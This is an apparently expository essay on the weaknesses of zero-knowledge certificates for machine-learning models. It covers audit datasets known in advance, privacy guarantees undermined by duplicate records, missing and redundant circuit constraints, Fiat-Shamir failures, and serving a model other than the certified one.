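*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy. In the usual scheme, a provider commits to its model, and sometimes to the training data, then proves in zero knowledge that the model passes a test on an audit dataset. The proof covers only that dataset, but the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on new cases from the same population.

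If the provider sees the audit dataset before committing to its model and training data, for instance because the dataset is a public benchmark, it can choose training data that makes the model do well on the audit examples and badly on others. All the cryptographic steps would still be correct, and a zero-knowledge proof of training wouldn't expose the trick, because the provider did train the committed model on the committed data.

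Luck and colleagues tried this with decision trees on six public datasets, mostly with 1,000 audit examples. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on fresh samples, worse than guessing between two answers. On three datasets, they also trained models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data but almost completely unequally on other data.

Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much. Luck and colleagues prove that a provider can always make every feature pass Welch's t-test, a standard check for a difference between two averages. In their experiments, this test and a similar one for differences in spread never detected the manipulated data.

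The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On census employment data, the manipulated networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit data and 69.8% on held-out data. That is a large gap, but an auditor who required 95% accuracy on the audit data would have rejected them. Luck and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and their formal proof covers only decision trees.

They also reviewed nine published certification schemes. Three are vulnerable, and three more are vulnerable if the auditor uses public data, an option their designers suggest. One of these, a 2020 scheme for decision trees, guarantees that a provider can't misstate a model's accuracy on a given dataset. The guarantee is correct, but it covers only that dataset. Nicolas Papernot, who worked on the review, also helped design two of the three schemes rated as vulnerable, so the criticism doesn't come only from rivals.

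The failed assumption is that the audit data is independent of the model. To restore it, the provider has to commit first, and the auditor then draws fresh examples, an order that *zkLLMPoT* already follows. Suppose the auditor wants the true error rate $\ell$ to be at most $t$, draws $n$ examples and accepts an observed error rate of up to $t + \delta$. Luck and colleagues show that

$$\Pr\big(\text{accept}\big) \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2} \quad \text{if } \ell > t + 2\delta$$

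apart from the negligible chance that the cryptography itself fails. With $t$ = 5%, $\delta$ = 2% and 10,000 examples, a model whose true error rate exceeds 9% passes with a probability of at most 0.07%. Halving $\delta$ requires four times as many examples for the same protection.

This repair is simple but can take a lot of computation. At roughly 50 seconds per text, as with *zkLLMPoT*, 10,000 proofs would take nearly six days on one graphics processor. The auditor also needs new data for each audit, because the provider learns the examples during the proof. Secure multi-party computation could keep the examples hidden, but it would add computation.

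The result is also only an average over the population the auditor samples from. If a group makes up 4% of an insurer's customers, a model could be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 5% error limit. An auditor who cares about that group has to test it separately.

### When the training data breaks the guarantee

For some properties, the problem remains even with fresh test data. In differentially private training, the provider limits how much each record can affect the model and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The provider can prove in zero knowledge that it followed this algorithm, but it chooses the amount of noise assuming that each person contributes one record. If someone's data appears several times, that person has less protection than the certificate implies, even though the provider carried out every training step correctly.

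Here the auditor has no test set to keep secret, and the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own key, and the provider could prove that every record has a different signer. They have not yet made this efficient or proved it secure against other kinds of manipulation, and leave both to later work. This is the most worrying case in their paper for a proof of training, because it concerns the training algorithm itself and has no complete fix.

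### Missing and redundant checks

Someone has to translate the training algorithm into the constraints that the proof covers. Programmers call the resulting set of constraints a circuit. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits (Short Paper)* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of error, which the rounding step in a training proof can illustrate:

- A soundness error means that a constraint is missing. Without a limit on the remainder, for example, the equation for rounding accepts false results.
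- A completeness error means that the constraints are too strict. If the limit on the remainder is too narrow, an honest prover can't make a proof.
- A correctness error means that the circuit describes the wrong calculation, such as an addition where the algorithm has a multiplication.

Missing constraints are the most dangerous flaw because the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. The proof shows that the prover knows values satisfying the constraints, but a false result may satisfy them too. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have already exploited missing constraints in deployed proof systems to forge transactions. It also describes circomlib-ml, a public library of circuits for neural networks, as lacking checks necessary for soundness.

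Overly strict constraints mainly harm honest provers. *zkFuzz* (2025) reports that RISC Zero, a widely used system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, silently rejected some valid runs. The paper describes a fuzzing tool, which runs software on many automatically generated inputs to look for faults. Fuzzing can find constraints that are too strict or too loose, but it can't show that no errors remain.

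Machine-learning circuits also contain many checks they don't need. The software that generates these circuits has a template for each operation, and each template includes every check the operation might need on its own. One layer may check that a number lies between 0 and 1,000 when the next layer already limits it to 500. Removing the redundant check saves proving time, but developers can easily remove a check that is needed.

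Xue and colleagues give a small example with three constraints:

$$x + y = 10, \qquad 0 \le x \le 10, \qquad 0 \le y \le 10$$

The limits on $x$ follow from the sum and the limits on $y$, and vice versa, so a developer could safely remove either set of limits. But if the developer removes both, the circuit accepts $x = -5$ and $y = 15$. The mistake is assuming that checks that are redundant individually are also redundant together.

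Their tool computes the possible range of each number and records which constraints lead to each conclusion. It then goes through the checks one by one, removing a check only if the remaining constraints still imply the same limits without circular reasoning. A separate program verifies each set of removals against a machine-checked proof that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same values as the original.

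The tool removed between 3% and 49% of the constraints from 13 circuits, which cut proving time by a third on average. A small language model's proving time fell by 73% after the tool removed 25% of its constraints, while an image classifier's fell by only 4% after it removed 23%. Proving time in these systems depends mostly on how many columns of values and lookup tables the circuit needs, so removing a constraint saves little unless it also eliminates a whole column or table. Even the best result makes proving less than four times as fast, which is small compared with a thousandfold overhead.

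The work doesn't find missing checks. If the original circuit accepts a false result, so will the smaller one. Redundant checks make review easier, because a reviewer can examine each template separately if it contains all the checks it needs. Once a tool removes some, the circuit's safety depends on constraints that may be several layers apart, and the reviewer has to rely on the tool's proof. All 13 circuits are also for inference, not training.

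### Challenges derived from a hash

In the Fiat-Shamir transformation, a prover replaces a live verifier's challenges with hashes of its own earlier messages. The hash has to cover everything the prover must fix before the challenge, which means the whole statement, all the commitments and every earlier message. If a programmer leaves something out, the prover may be able to change it after learning the challenge.

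*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that the method can fail even without such a mistake. For certain specially constructed computations, a prover using a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol could get a proof of a false statement accepted.

The failed assumption is that the hash function behaves like a source of perfectly random numbers. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains that security proofs rely on ideal models of this kind, which can give designers confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. Cryptographers already knew that the usual proof techniques could not justify the method in general from standard assumptions. The 2025 result is more troubling because it concerns a type of proof that people actually use.

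The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. He notes that researchers have published dozens of papers on such failures since 1986, and considers the new cases less strange than the old ones but still "highly contrived".

This assessment seems fair for proofs of training, as long as the prover doesn't control how the computation is written. Training a neural network is an ordinary calculation, and an auditor can generate the circuit from a public description with public software. An auditor who accepts a circuit from the prover takes a larger risk, and testing the circuit's outputs on a few examples would not be enough. A live verifier can avoid the problem by picking the challenges herself, but the proof then convinces only her.

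### The certified model and the one in service

After an audit, a company could still answer its customers with a different model, unless it proves that each answer came from the committed one. In the scheme Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor publishes the commitment, perhaps with a signature. The company then sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's input.

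Such proofs are still slow. The fastest published prover needs roughly 0.3 seconds per token for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so a 500-token answer would take two and a half minutes to prove. A company could instead prove a random sample of its answers, if it had to commit to all of them before learning which ones the customers or the auditor would check.

Even a company that intends to use the certified model may run a slightly different one. The proof covers the integer copy, while the service probably runs the floating-point original because it is much faster.

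The weights needn't differ much. With 16 binary digits after the point, two floating-point versions of ResNet-20 that round to the same integers can be at most about 0.008 apart, compared with 71 for independently trained networks. An auditor with access to the original weights can round them and check that they match the commitment. But floating-point and integer computations also round differently at every layer, and a small difference can change a close decision. A provider might also train a network so that rounding changes its behaviour.

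A test on fresh inputs can measure how often the two versions disagree. If they give the same decision on 10,000 random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.03% of such inputs. The auditor still needs evidence that the tested floating-point model is the one in service. Trusted hardware that hashes the weights as it loads them could provide this evidence, but the auditor would again have to trust the manufacturer.

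The company could also avoid the difference by serving the integer model. After a zero-knowledge proof of training, the integers are the trained model. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent its weights exactly if the weights have 16 binary digits after the point and lie between −256 and 256, but floating-point calculations may still round differently from the integer ones. A proof of the floating-point calculations would remove this difference. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) cites a 2022 paper on such proofs, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to develop them for training.

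### Are these faults easier to fix than those of Proof-of-Learning?

A supporter of cryptographic proofs could argue, largely correctly, that people can find and fix these faults, whereas Proof-of-Learning's assumption that forging a proof takes at least as much computation as training depends on unsolved theory. Drawing the audit data after the commitment is a simple change with a provable benefit, and adding a missing constraint permanently closes that gap.

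The contrast is weaker when the challenges are derived from a hash, because the usual security argument then also relies on an assumption about real hash functions that nobody can prove. But cryptographers have studied this method for forty years, and a verifier who doesn't trust it can choose the challenges live. Proof-of-Learning has no similar way to avoid its unproved assumption, except in ownership disputes that a timestamp can settle.

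Fixing a fault also requires someone to notice it. A proof that exploits a missing constraint looks the same to the verifier as an honest one, and the values that would reveal the difference are secret. By contrast, a Proof-of-Learning record contains the checkpoints and refers to the data, so a later verifier can apply a better test, such as Fang and colleagues' scaled tolerance, to an old record.

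If a researcher finds years later that a circuit lacks a constraint, the certificates that depend on that circuit lose their value. Honest provers then have to make new ones, which they can do only if they have kept the data and enough of the training record. Redoing the proof for a single model answer may take minutes, but redoing one that took a thousand times as much work as the training run itself could be unaffordable. The circuit for a training run therefore needs careful checking before proving starts.
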